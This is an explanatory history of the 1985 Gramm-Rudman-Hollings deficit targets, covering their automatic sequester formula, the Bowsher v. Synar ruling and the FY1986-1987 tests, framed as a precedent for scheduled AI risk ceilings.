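# The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets, 1985 to 1990, and what they suggest about declining AI risk ceilings

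## The federal budget and its deficits before 1985

In December 1985 the United States enacted yearly limits on the federal budget deficit, the amount by which the government's spending exceeds its revenue. The limits were to fall to zero by 1991 and were backed by automatic spending cuts. Actual deficits kept exceeding the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), Congress extended the schedule by two years in 1987 and switched in 1990 to controls on new spending and tax decisions. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want an AI risk ceiling, a stated upper limit on that danger, that would also fall on a set schedule. The deficit targets are a detailed record of a government trying to meet limits that fell on a schedule.

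### Terms and institutions

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY1985 began on 1 October 1984. The deficit is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue in one fiscal year. The debt is what the government owes from past deficits, with interest. It changes slowly because a single year's deficit is small relative to the total, and it keeps growing even if the government halves the deficit.

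Congress votes on agencies' authority to spend, not directly on how much money leaves the Treasury in a given year. The money goes out later, at a pace that depends on the program. Budget documents call the money actually spent "outlays", which count toward the deficit. In slow programs such as public housing, outlays can take five years or more to catch up with the authority granted (Poterba, Stockman and Schultze, 1994, *Budget Policy*). Cutting this year's authority for a slow program therefore does little to reduce this year's deficit, and a good part of this year's outlays results from votes by earlier Congresses.

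Congress votes every year on discretionary spending, which includes most of the defense budget, through appropriation bills. Direct spending follows from standing law. Anyone who meets the conditions for a pension or a health benefit gets it, and the total is the sum of those claims. Direct spending therefore grows without a new vote, particularly where the law ties benefits to inflation. *Balancing the Federal Budget and Limiting Federal Spending* (Ellwood, Fitt and colleagues, 1982) projected a deficit of $152 billion in FY1985 on outlays of $910 billion, of which defense, pensions, Medicare (health insurance for the elderly), other benefits and interest would take $807 billion. Even if Congress had eliminated all other spending, including highways and law enforcement, the projected deficit would still have been about $50 billion.

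Judging whether a proposal saves money requires a baseline, which is a projection of what would happen without it. The Congressional Budget Office (1985) mostly assumed in its baseline that tax and benefit laws would stay the same and that nondefense discretionary spending would keep pace with inflation. For defense, it extended the path in the latest budget resolution, Congress's yearly plan for total spending and revenue. A baseline is therefore partly a convention, and it can change a lot in a short time. In February 1985, the Congressional Budget Office projected deficits near $300 billion by 1990. Later that year, after Congress had adopted a new budget resolution, it projected a gradual fall from $210 billion to $120 billion if Congress carried out the resolution in full, and much of that improvement depended on laws that had not yet been passed.

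The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, both project the deficit, and they often disagree. In early 1982 OMB projected a deficit of $107 billion for FY1983 and CBO projected $176 billion. The actual deficit was $208 billion. OMB had assumed faster economic growth than CBO and counted on spending cuts that the administration had not yet specified. CBO was closer, but a year earlier, before Congress passed the large tax cut of 1981, it had projected a small surplus for FY1983. A third body, the General Accounting Office (GAO), audits the government on Congress's behalf. Congress can remove its head, which became important in 1986.

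### How the deficit grew

Between FY1980 and FY1985, the deficit nearly tripled in dollars and roughly doubled as a share of gross national product (GNP), the measure of national output that American budget documents used at the time. The figures below come from Poterba and colleagues, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Fiscal year | Deficit ($ billion) | Outlays (% of GNP) | Receipts (% of GNP) | Deficit (% of GNP) |
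|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 73.8 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 2.8 |
| 1981 | 78.9 | 22.7 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| 1982 | 127.9 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| 1983 | 207.8 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 185.3 | 23.1 | 18.1 | 5.0 |
| 1985 | 212.3 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 5.4 |

The deficit had averaged 0.8 percent of GNP in the 1960s and 2.1 percent in the 1970s.

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, promising to cut taxes, rebuild the military and balance the budget. The tax cut came first. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 lowered income tax rates by 5 percent in October 1981, 10 percent in July 1982 and another 10 percent in July 1983, and gave businesses more generous write-offs for investment. OMB estimated that by FY1985 the Act was reducing revenue by about $170 billion a year. Congress recovered some of this revenue with tax increases in 1982 and 1984, which together raised roughly $48 billion in FY1985.

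These estimates look too large beside the table, where receipts fall by less than one percent of GNP over the five years. Receipts fell so little partly because payroll taxes for Social Security, the public pension system, were rising, and partly because of inflation. Before 1985 the tax brackets were fixed in dollars, so rising prices pushed people into higher brackets and raised their taxes without a vote in Congress. Without the 1981 Act, revenue would have climbed. The OMB figures also don't account for people working or investing differently when tax rates change. The economist Lawrence Lindsey, whose work Poterba and colleagues cite, attributed at most half of the increase in the deficit to the tax changes and much of the rest to military spending.

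Defense spending rose from 5.0 percent of GNP in FY1980 to 6.4 percent in FY1985. Interest on the debt rose from 2.0 to 3.3 percent, partly because deficits had added to the debt and partly because interest rates were higher even after adjusting for inflation. Payments to individuals grew only slightly, and all other spending fell from 4.7 to 3.4 percent.

A deep recession in 1981 and 1982 widened the deficit further. In a recession tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise, so the deficit grows even if Congress does nothing. Economists try to remove this effect by estimating what the deficit would have been with unemployment at a normal level. On that measure, by calendar year, the 1983 deficit falls by half, from 5.2 percent of GNP to 2.6 percent, but the 1985 deficit falls only from 4.9 percent to 4.2. The recession had ended, but a large deficit remained. Penner (1985), then CBO's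 director, told the Senate Budget Committee in February 1985 that the economy had grown by 6.8 percent in 1984, the fastest rate since 1951. Such fast growth would normally have shrunk the deficit considerably. Most of the remaining deficit resulted from decisions about taxes and spending, and Congress and the president would have to change those policies to remove it.

How much of the deficit's growth came from lower receipts depends on the starting year. From FY1980 to FY1983, receipts fell by 1.3 percent of GNP while outlays rose by 2.2 percent, so lower receipts accounted for a bit over a third of the growth. Measured from FY1981, when receipts were unusually high, their share was more than half. In a January 1983 radio address (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan blamed the deficit on falling inflation, the recession, interest, defense needs and the survival of most domestic programs, but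 did not list the tax cut as a cause.

### Attempts to require balance

Congress had already outlawed deficits once, in 1978, when it added a sentence to a law about the International Monetary Fund requiring that, from FY1981, "the total budget outlays of the Federal Government shall not exceed its receipts". In 1980, with the date approaching, it replaced this with a statement that Congress "reaffirms its commitment" to balancing the budget. The FY1981 deficit was $79 billion. A version of the sentence is still in the US Code, and Budget Counsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)* notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

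Supporters of a constitutional amendment saw this as proof that Congress could not bind itself by statute, since any Congress can ignore or repeal what an earlier one enacted. Others replied, as Ellwood and colleagues report, that it proved only that declarations are not enough, and that a real change in procedure might still work. The 1985 Act in effect tested the second view.

The amendment had its best chance in 1982. On 4 August the Senate approved a text by 69 votes to 31, two more than the two-thirds required. Congress would have had to adopt a budget before each fiscal year in which planned outlays did not exceed planned receipts, unless three-fifths of each chamber voted for a specific deficit. Congress could waive the rule in a declared war. Actual outlays could not exceed the plan, but actual receipts could fall short of it, so that an unexpected recession would not force immediate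 cuts or tax increases. The text contained no penalty for failing to adopt a budget and left enforcement to later legislation. However, it also made the legal limit on federal debt permanent unless three-fifths of each chamber voted to raise it, which would have constrained borrowing in practice.

Many economists disliked the proposed amendment because deficits soften recessions, and a rule that pushes the government to raise taxes or cut spending during a recession makes it worse. Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, objected that economic policy did not belong in the Constitution. Supporters bypassed his committee and forced a vote of the full House on 1 October 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *A Balanced Budget Constitutional Amendment* (2018) gives the result as 236 to 187, which was 46 votes short of two-thirds. Ellwood and colleagues had doubted that ratification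 would settle much, writing that a future majority that disliked the rule would look for a way around it and might well find one.

Reagan's budget for FY1984, which went to Congress in early 1983, proposed a standby tax that would begin in FY1986 if the deficit was above 2.5 percent of GNP. The staff summary for the Senate Finance Committee lists an excise on crude oil among the tax's components. The tax would not start unless Congress had first passed the president's spending cuts. Congress never enacted the proposal, and the FY1986 deficit came to 5.3 percent of GNP, more than twice the trigger. Poterba and colleagues treat the proposal as a forerunner of the 1985 Act. Both tied an automatic and unwelcome consequence to a number, while the 1978 law set a number without a consequence.

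### Public opinion and the deadlock of 1985

Voters liked balanced budgets but opposed nearly every way of achieving one. In the Gallup polls that Poterba and colleagues collected for the 1980s, more than half of Americans supported a balanced-budget amendment each time, and nearly three-quarters did early in the decade. Support rarely rose above 25 percent for tax increases or above 10 percent for cuts in benefit programs. Defense was the one large item that people seemed willing to cut, but Reagan wanted to increase defense spending more than any other.

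The pattern was older than Reagan's presidency. In January 1979 the pollster Louis Harris found 69 percent in favor of a balanced-budget amendment and the same share in favor of a major cutback in federal spending. But only 19 percent would accept cuts in help for the elderly, the disabled and the poor, 20 percent in health and 24 percent in education. These answers are less irrational than they look, because pollsters seldom made people choose between taxes and programs, and many people thought no choice was necessary. In another poll a month later, 71 percent agreed that cutting waste and inefficiency would be enough to balance the budget.

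Members of Congress faced the same lopsided incentives. In *Reconcilable Differences*, Gilmour (1990) writes that balancing the budget was "everyone's third priority, but nobody's first". Gilmour points to the subsidy for beekeepers, who are few and well organized, while the taxpayers who fund it hardly notice. A deficit spreads its cost even more thinly, over the whole population and future years. The deficits of the mid-1980s also came with strong growth and low inflation, so they seemed harmless.

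The 1985 budget fight supports this. Senate Republicans put together a plan that froze defense spending after inflation and skipped a year's cost-of-living increase in Social Security pensions, which angered both parties' supporters. It passed only when Vice President George Bush broke a 49 to 49 tie, after one senator had come from surgery on a stretcher to vote. The Democratic House passed a plan with similar total savings that kept the pension increase and cut defense more deeply. Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Thomas O'Neill, then agreed between themselves that taxes would not increase, defense would get the higher Senate figure, and pensions would rise in full. Each side protected what it cared about most, which left a larger deficit. The budget resolution that Congress adopted in August assumed a deficit of $171.9 billion, and even that depended on $55.5 billion of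 savings that Congress had not yet legislated.

When Congress returned from its August recess, it had to take up a bill to raise the federal debt limit. The limit caps the total amount the government may borrow, and the Treasury expected to reach it in October. The limit does little to restrain deficits, because Congress has already settled taxes and spending by the time the debt reaches it. But if Congress fails to raise it, the government cannot borrow to pay its bills, so a debt-limit bill is a good vehicle for proposals that might not pass alone. This bill was more awkward than most because it had to raise the limit above $2 trillion, when the debt subject to the limit had first passed $1 trillion in FY1982. Gilmour observes that a senator could defend such a vote more easily if the same bill also promised to balance the budget. The deficit targets became law as an attachment to that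 bill, and the revised targets of 1987 as an attachment to another debt-limit bill.

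## The 1985 Act: yearly deficit targets enforced by automatic cuts

### From debt-limit bill to law

The debt-limit bill reached the Senate without a separate House vote, because House rules at the time treated such a bill as passed once Congress adopted its budget resolution. There, Republicans Phil Gramm of Texas and Warren Rudman of New Hampshire and Democrat Ernest Hollings of South Carolina offered an amendment to require a balanced budget within six years. According to Snedeker (1987), in *The Economics of Defense*, Gramm had already joined Jim Wright, the Democratic House majority leader, in proposing automatic deficit control in 1981, but that bill did not pass.

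The Senate took up the bill on 3 October and passed it, with the amendment, on 10 October, according to the dated history at the end of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-177* (1985). The House wanted changes, and the two chambers exchanged amendments and negotiated in conference committees for the next two months. On 11 December the House accepted the final text by 271 votes to 154 and the Senate by 61 to 31. Reagan signed it the next day.

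The delay left the Treasury close to its borrowing limit, and in September it cashed in securities that belonged to the Social Security trust funds, which hold the program's reserves. The final law ordered the Treasury to replace the securities and pay the lost interest. A temporary increase in the debt limit, enacted on 14 November, ran out on 6 December, so the Treasury could not add to the debt when members voted on the final text. Members also used the bill to condemn the hijackers of the cruise ship Achille Lauro and to ask the tax committees for a minimum tax on corporations.

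### The targets and the margin

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set a deficit target for each of six fiscal years. The table compares the targets with the baseline deficits from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1986), published two months after the Act.

| Fiscal year | Deficit target ($ billion) | Margin ($ billion) | Baseline deficit, February 1986 ($ billion) |
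|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | 0 | 208 |
| 1987 | 144 | 10 | 181 |
| 1988 | 108 | 10 | 165 |
| 1989 | 72 | 10 | 144 |
| 1990 | 36 | 10 | 120 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 104 |

The first target matched the deficit that Congress had assumed in its August budget resolution. The target fell by $27.9 billion the next year and by $36 billion a year after that. The baseline deficit was also falling, but more slowly, and the gaps between the baseline and the targets for FY1987 to FY1991 add up to $354 billion.

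From FY1987 to FY1990, the projected deficit could exceed the target by up to $10 billion without triggering automatic cuts. If it exceeded the target by more than that, the president had to cancel enough spending to remove the entire excess. For example, a projected excess of $11 billion required $11 billion in cuts, not just the $1 billion above the margin.

FY1986 had its own rule because five months of it would be over before any cuts could begin. The Act multiplied that year's excess over the target by seven twelfths and limited the cut to $11.7 billion. As a result, CBO counted a projected deficit of $208.3 billion as complying with a target of $171.9 billion.

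The Act did not list cuts or raise taxes to meet the targets. Congress and the president had to find the savings through later legislation, using any mix of taxes and spending. The president's yearly budget had to meet the target, with spending and revenue at "such levels as the President may consider most desirable and feasible". Neither chamber could take up a budget resolution with a deficit above the target, but three-fifths of the Senate could waive that rule. When the resolution came back from conference, three-fifths of the House members voting could also waive it.

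The Congressional Research Service explains that a budget resolution restrains only new bills, and that members enforce it by raising objections on the floor. The deficit targets also covered the effects of laws already in force. Congress had to meet the target even if benefit payments grew or tax receipts fell short without any new vote. If it failed, the penalty was a sequester, the automatic cancellation of spending.

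### The snapshot and the president's orders

From FY1987 on, the same timetable applied every year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August | CBO and OMB take the snapshot, a projection of revenue, outlays and growth for the coming fiscal year |
| 20 August | They send a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO |
| 25 August | The Comptroller General reports to the president and Congress, giving the cut for each account |
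| 1 September | The president issues an initial order |
| 1 October | The fiscal year begins, and agencies hold back the money named in the order |
| 5 October | CBO and OMB update their report |
| 10 October | The Comptroller General updates the GAO report |
| 15 October | The president issues a final order, which either cancels the money or releases it |
| 15 November | The Comptroller General reports on whether the final order followed the law |

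CBO and OMB had to produce a single set of numbers. When they could not agree on an item, they averaged their figures and listed what each had originally proposed. The average could still be far from the actual result. For FY1983, averaging the two offices' early forecasts would have given a deficit of $141.5 billion, but the actual deficit was $208 billion.

The snapshot also used its own accounting rules. Where Congress had not yet passed an appropriation for the coming year, forecasters had to assume last year's dollar amount, with no increase for inflation. They also had to assume that most expiring programs would end on schedule. These rules lowered the projected FY1987 deficit from $181.3 billion in CBO's ordinary baseline to $166.6 billion. A sequester that removed the remaining excess over the target would have cut spending by about $37 billion relative to the ordinary baseline, because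 programs would also have lost the inflation increases included in that baseline.

In October the forecasters could add the effects of new laws and regulations but had to keep August's economic and technical assumptions, so neither a more optimistic growth forecast nor bad economic news in September could change the estimated excess over the deficit target. Congress therefore knew how much it had to save, but it had very little time, since it usually returned from its summer recess in September and the final order came in mid-October.

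The president had almost no discretion, because the Act required his orders to repeat the Comptroller General's figures and barred him from recalculating them. It also barred courts from reviewing GAO's economic data, assumptions and methods, so nobody could delay a sequester by suing over a growth forecast. The Comptroller General had some discretion, because GAO could depart from the joint report if it explained why.

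The drafters expected a constitutional challenge to this arrangement. They gave any member of Congress the right to sue, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and wrote a fallback in case the challenge succeeded, as it did in July 1986. The fallback kept the timetable, but the cuts would no longer be automatic. CBO and OMB would report to a joint committee made up of both chambers' budget committees, which would have five days to turn the report into a resolution. The cuts would take effect only if both chambers passed the resolution and the president signed it.

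### How the formula divided the cuts

Half of the cuts had to come from defense and half from everything else, although defense made up only about 27 percent of projected outlays. The formula first reduced, to zero if necessary, the yearly cost-of-living increases in civil service and military pensions and a few smaller programs. It credited half of the pension savings to defense.

The automatic cuts then took a limited amount from a group of specially protected programs. They could reduce each Medicare payment for a covered service by at most 1 percent in FY1986 and 2 percent in later years, and the same limits applied to veterans' medical care, community health centers and Indian health services. New student loans would carry a higher fee, and the government would pay lenders a smaller subsidy.

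All remaining non-exempt programs lost a uniform percentage. With some exceptions for defense in FY1986, that percentage applied to each program, project and activity separately, so an agency could not spare one project by cutting another more deeply. No order could eliminate a program or make anyone ineligible for a benefit.

The list of programs exempt from the automatic cuts runs to several pages. It includes Social Security benefits and their cost-of-living increases, veterans' pensions, Medicaid (health insurance for the poor), food stamps, the main cash welfare programs and dozens of smaller accounts, such as the president's salary. Interest on the debt was exempt because failing to pay it would have been a default. Although its benefits were exempt, Social Security still counted toward the deficit used for the targets, even though the same Act removed it from the official budget totals.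 A surplus in Social Security's trust funds therefore helped the government meet its target.

Each exemption left less spending to absorb the same cut. For example, if the government plans to spend $200 billion on defense and $800 billion on other programs, and the projected deficit is $40 billion above the target, defense and the other programs each have to save $20 billion. Defense loses 10 percent, and with no exemptions the other programs lose 2.5 percent. If $500 billion of the other programs is exempt, the same $20 billion has to come from the remaining $300 billion, a 6.7 percent cut. If another $100 billion is protected by a 2 percent limit, those programs give up $2 billion, and the last $200 billion has to supply the remaining $18 billion, a 9 percent cut. Exempting an $80 billion program from that last group raises the cut for the rest of the group to 15 percent.

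The Congressional Budget Office worked through the real formula in February 1986, using its own forecast for FY1987 and an excess of $22.6 billion.

| Step | Defense | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the excess ($ billion) | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Savings from pension increases ($ billion) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Savings from protected programs ($ billion) | none | 1.5 |
| Left for the uniform cut ($ billion) | 10.7 | 9.2 |
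| Outlays open to the uniform cut ($ billion) | 171.9 | 109.5 |
| Uniform cut (percent) | 6.2 | 8.4 |

The percentage cuts rose steeply as the excess grew, because cuts to the protected programs had already reached their limits. Each further $10 billion of excess added about 3 percentage points to the defense cut and 4.5 points to the cut in exposed domestic programs. An excess of $50 billion would have cut defense by about 14 percent and those domestic programs by about 21 percent.

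In CBO's figures, the uniform cut applied to about 27 percent of all outlays, and the protected programs also contributed a little. Snedeker, an Air Force major writing at a military staff college, complained that the whole burden fell on 15 percent of the budget, which seems too low. That figure is closer to the share of nondefense outlays exposed to the cut, which was 14 percent.

The order cancelled authority to spend, but the targets counted outlays, so cuts to programs that spent their money slowly saved little in the first year. To save $10.7 billion in defense outlays during FY1987, the president would have had to cancel $21.1 billion of authority. Cancelling $8.5 billion of authority for weapons procurement would have saved only $1.1 billion in the first year, while cancelling $4.3 billion for military pay would have saved $4.2 billion.

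### Suspension for war and weak growth

The targets and the sequester did not apply while a declaration of war by Congress was in effect. The Korean and Vietnam wars would not have qualified, because Congress did not declare war in either.

Congress could vote to suspend the targets when growth was weak. CBO's director had to notify Congress if CBO or OMB found that the economy was likely to shrink for two quarters in a row, at any time from the previous quarter to a year ahead. The director also had to notify Congress if the Commerce Department reported growth below 1 percent in each of the two latest quarters. The majority leader of each chamber then had to introduce a resolution to suspend the targets for the rest of the current fiscal year, the next year or both. The budget committees had five days to consider it, and each chamber had another five to vote on it, without amendments. The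 resolution took effect only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it, and it could not undo a final order the president had already issued.

These provisions partly met the economists' objection that a balanced-budget rule makes recessions worse, but they did not cover an ordinary slowdown. If growth dropped from 3.5 percent to 1.5 percent, receipts would fall short and the projected deficit would rise, but the slowdown would not meet the conditions for a suspension. The government would have to cut spending or raise taxes while the economy was weakening.

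### Why the cuts were meant to be unwelcome

The sponsors saw an advantage in the crudeness of uniform cuts, which take the same share from useful programs as from wasteful ones. Gramm told the Senate Finance Committee in May 2011 that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He argued that members of Congress create spending programs because they care about them, so a threat to those programs forces members to act. The Fiscal Times' *The Deficit Deal that Lowers the Debt Ceiling* (2011) reports that Gramm advised making the automatic cuts in new budget rules so tough that Congress would do everything it could to avoid them.

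By then Gramm had a reason to describe the sequester this way. A Senate Budget Committee bulletin notes that none of the three orders the law required had been left unchanged, and that record looks better if the orders were only ever a threat. But the 1985 text supports Gramm's account. The initial order only withheld money, which left Congress six weeks to replace it. The president could send an alternative plan with the order, and the Senate had special procedures for passing a substitute quickly if it also met the target.

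For the threat to work, both parties had to dislike the cuts more than they disliked a compromise. The equal split suited this purpose because Reagan wanted more money for defense and House Democrats wanted more for domestic programs. One provision seems designed to keep the two halves together. If a president refused to carry out part of the order, such as the defense cuts, by claiming it was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court agreed, the entire order became void, including the domestic cuts.

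As in the bargain of the previous summer, however, each side had protected what mattered most to it. Reagan's standby tax proposal of 1983 would have raised taxes automatically, but the sequester only cut spending, so a politician whose main concern was keeping taxes low risked no automatic tax increase if negotiations failed. The exemptions also spared Social Security and the largest programs for the poor, which many Democrats would have fought hardest to keep.

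The cuts were also easy to avoid. The Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, a conservative think tank's defense of the mechanism, points out that Congress could rescind a sequester by a simple majority, and argues for a higher threshold. With the president's signature, Congress could also change the targets themselves. The threat of cuts was therefore strongest when the parties disagreed about what to do instead. If both found the cuts intolerable, they could agree to cancel them, which was much easier than agreeing on how to reduce the deficit.

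### Weaknesses visible in the text

The snapshot compared the forecast deficit with the target, and no later step compared the actual deficit with it. If the actual deficit came in above the target, no cut followed, and the overshoot was not added to the next year's required savings. If the cause of the overshoot persisted, it would show up in the next August forecast, but the extra debt from the missed year would remain.

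Forecast errors were large compared with the amounts at stake. In February 1986, CBO's projection of the FY1987 deficit under the Act's rules ranged from $139 billion with fast growth, which would have required no sequester, to $208 billion in a recession. That range is nearly twice the $36 billion by which the target fell each year. Between November 1985 and January 1986, CBO raised its estimate of FY1986 outlays by $16 billion, about half of it because farm prices were lower than expected. It also calculated that a lasting rise of one percentage point in interest rates would add $10 billion to interest costs in FY1987, equal to the entire margin. Since interest was exempt, other programs would have had to absorb the increase.

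The test also gave forecasters a reason to be optimistic. OMB worked for a president who wanted to avoid defense cuts, and CBO worked for a Congress that wanted to avoid cuts in general. Their forecasts were averaged, so if OMB alone lowered its deficit forecast by $20 billion, the joint figure fell by only $10 billion. But that could be enough to bring the projected excess within the margin and avoid the sequester.

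After the final order on 15 October, the Act provided for no second sequester that fiscal year. Congress could pass a costly bill in November, with more than ten months of the fiscal year left, without triggering further automatic cuts. The Heritage Foundation wanted to close this gap as well.

The Act also counted only one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government could meet the target by selling an asset or delaying a payment until the next fiscal year, without changing any lasting policy. It did both later in the decade. The test also gave no credit for savings in later years. A change in pension rules that saved $1 billion in its first year and $20 billion in its tenth counted for no more in the first year's test than a $1 billion land sale. The enforcement rules expired on 30 September 1991, the last day of the only fiscal year with a target of zero,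 so the Act required a balanced budget for just one year.

The formula also gave Congress little reason to cut individual programs early. Even if Congress had already cut a program through ordinary legislation, the uniform cut could still apply to it if the rest of the budget grew too much. Supporters who agreed to a cut in June could see the program lose more money in October because other committees had made no cuts.

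Supporters of exempt programs had even less reason to bargain, as the Congressional Research Service observes, because a sequester could not cut those programs. In CBO's figures for FY1987, about $400 billion of nondefense outlays were exempt, more than half of the total, and most of that was Social Security and interest. Nobody could negotiate the interest bill down directly, but supporters of Social Security could safely let the talks fail. Most of the resulting cuts would fall on defense and on roughly $100 billion of unprotected domestic spending.

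## 1986 and 1987: the court ruling, the missed targets and the new schedule

### The first sequester

The Act's first test came about five weeks after Reagan signed it. On 15 January 1986, CBO and OMB projected a FY1986 deficit of $220.5 billion, $48.6 billion above the target of $171.9 billion. However, the Act capped that year's sequester at $11.7 billion, seven-twelfths of a $20 billion annual limit (CBO and OMB, *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1986*, 1986). Even a sequester that worked perfectly would therefore leave the deficit about $37 billion above the target. Reagan (1986) issued the order on 1 February, to take effect on 1 March, and told Congress that it would eliminate "the $11.7 billion deficit excess", although the projected excess was about four times that amount.

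The uniform cut came to 4.9 percent for defense programs and 4.3 percent for the other programs exposed to it.

| Step | Defense | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the required cut ($ billion) | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Savings from cancelled cost-of-living increases ($ billion) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Savings from specially protected programs ($ billion) | none | 0.40 |
| Left for the uniform cut ($ billion) | 5.35 | 4.91 |
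| Outlays open to the uniform cut ($ billion) | 109.3 | 114.8 |
| Uniform cut (percent) | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Civil service and military retirees lost a cost-of-living increase of about 3.1 percent. Medicare supplied $300 million of the savings from protected programs. Reagan's decision to exempt military pay, under a power available only in FY1986, increased the percentage cut in the rest of defense. He exempted 93 percent of that pay, which removed more than $60 billion of outlays from the calculation. With that money included, a cut of about 3 percent would have been enough, but it would have applied to military pay as well as to weapons and operations.

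An order to cut spending did not always reduce it. In OMB and CBO's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1987* (August 1986), CBO found no evidence that the Postal Service had taken steps to spend less in response to the order, and the administration appeared to have no way to make it do so. OMB expected the Postal Service to comply but acknowledged questions about how much it had saved.

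FY1986 ended with a deficit of $221.2 billion, a record in dollars and $49.3 billion above the target. The January projection, less the sequester, implied a deficit of about $209 billion, but revenue was about $7 billion lower than projected and spending was more than $5 billion higher than projected after the sequester. The Act had no penalty for missing the target. FY1986 is a weak test of the targets, though, because the year was already ten weeks old when the Act became law and the $11.7 billion limit ruled out a sequester large enough to close the gap.

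### Bowsher v. Synar

Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of the signing, and eleven other members of Congress later joined him. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents federal workers, filed a nearly identical suit because some of its members had lost their cost-of-living increases. Reagan had made part of the same complaint when he signed the Act, objecting that it let the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, exercise authority over the president.

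A panel of three federal judges heard the case first. It rejected the argument that Congress had handed over too much of its power, pointing out that the Supreme Court had allowed an unelected official to set prices during the Second World War. But it ruled in February 1986 that the Comptroller General could not order the cuts. The deficit targets stayed in force, and Reagan said in a statement published by the American Presidency Project that the decision did not invalidate the whole Act and that he expected Congress to approve the cuts itself if the Supreme Court agreed with the panel.

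The Supreme Court agreed on 7 July 1986, by seven votes to two, with Chief Justice Warren Burger writing for five of the seven. The deciding issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) was who could dismiss the Comptroller General. The president nominates him from a list that congressional leaders recommend, but only Congress can remove him, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a reason such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The president can veto the resolution, but two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Burger reasoned that officials obey whoever can remove them. If Congress can remove the official who carries out a law, it in effect controls how the law is carried out, which the Constitution does not allow. This is a problem even if Congress never uses the power, because an official who wants to keep the job already has a reason to please it.

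The Act's defenders replied that the Comptroller General was only doing arithmetic. The Court answered that he had to interpret the Act, use his own judgment about the estimates and decide how much to cut, and that the president then had to follow his figures exactly. The FY1986 sequester supports the Court. GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986) records that CBO and OMB had left $6.3 billion of unspent Pentagon money out of the calculation. GAO found no legal basis for this and put the money back, which cancelled another $309 million of defense spending authority. CBO and OMB had also disagreed about whether the sequester covered a subsidy for interest on the Washington transit system's bonds, and GAO decided that it did not. GAO had to interpret the law in both cases, though the changes were too small to affect the overall percentages.

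Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had little practical control over the Comptroller General because it could remove him only for a stated cause and after a hearing. White also thought that removal by joint resolution would take more agreement between the parties than impeachment. Overriding a veto of the resolution would take two-thirds of both chambers, while removal by impeachment takes a simple majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate. Burger replied that the separation of powers cannot depend on a judge's view of how well an official gets along with Congress. White's account of the politics is plausible, but the majority's rule depended on who holds the power of removal, regardless of how likely Congress was to use it.

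Lawyers for GAO and Congress asked the Court to strike down the 1921 law on removal instead, which would have saved the automatic cuts. The Court refused because GAO had many other duties, the change might have made its head answerable to the president, and the 1985 Act already contained a fallback. GAO had not asked for the job, but according to the lower court, the House wanted GAO involved because it believed OMB was biased toward the president. The lower court added that Congress might not have passed automatic cuts without this protection.

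### A sequester that needed a vote

Under the fallback, the CBO and OMB report went through a joint committee to both chambers, and the cuts took effect only if they passed it and the president signed it. Under the original procedure, the cuts went ahead unless Congress and the president agreed on something else, so the fallback reversed the result of a failure to agree. The threat of a sequester became much weaker because either chamber could stop one by voting no. Members also lost the ability to blame a formula. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, said in the Los Angeles Times' *The House* that Congress would have to make cuts "the old-fashioned way--by voting for them".

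The ruling also put the FY1986 cuts in doubt, more than four months after they had taken effect. The Los Angeles Times reported in *House Reaffirms ’86 Spending Cutbacks High Court Rejected* that the cuts were void unless Congress approved them within 60 days. William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, warned that dropping them would add $15 billion to $20 billion to the FY1987 deficit. Groups representing retired civil servants and others lobbied for exceptions, but Speaker O'Neill refused, saying, "You let one out, the whole thing falls apart." The House approved the cuts 339 to 72, and the Senate agreed. *Public Law 99-366* (U.S. Congress, 1986) made the president's order law, effective 1 March. Reagan signed it on 31 July, calling the cuts "an imperfect way" to reduce the deficit (Reagan Library, 1986).

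The lopsided vote is weak evidence that Congress would have imposed a new sequester. Agencies had been working with the smaller budgets for months, constituents had already felt the cuts, and restoring the money would have increased a record deficit.

### The FY1987 test

In the first snapshot after the ruling, in August 1986, OMB projected a FY1987 deficit of $156.2 billion and CBO projected $170.6 billion. The average, $163.4 billion, was $19.4 billion above the $144 billion target. Only $0.9 billion of the difference between the two offices' projections came from their economic forecasts. The rest came from different assumptions about matters such as how fast the Pentagon would spend its money and whether $4.3 billion of advance payments to farmers would go out in FY1987.

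Congress could avoid a $19.4 billion sequester by saving $9.4 billion, which would lower the projected deficit to $154 billion, the target plus the $10 billion margin. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Sends $9.4-Billion Budget Cut to Congress* reported that the joint committee recommended exactly that amount "with a resounding lack of enthusiasm". The margin was meant to prevent small forecasting differences from triggering large cuts, but in practice it raised Congress's target to $154 billion.

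Congress was also adding exemptions through unrelated laws. One act barred cuts to the Panama Canal Commission that would lead to a payment to Panama. Another bill, awaiting Reagan's signature in August 1986, would guarantee full payments to Guam, Puerto Rico and other territories. Neither changed the list of exemptions in the 1985 Act, so OMB and CBO had conflicting instructions. They urged Congress to make any further exemptions by amending the 1985 Act.

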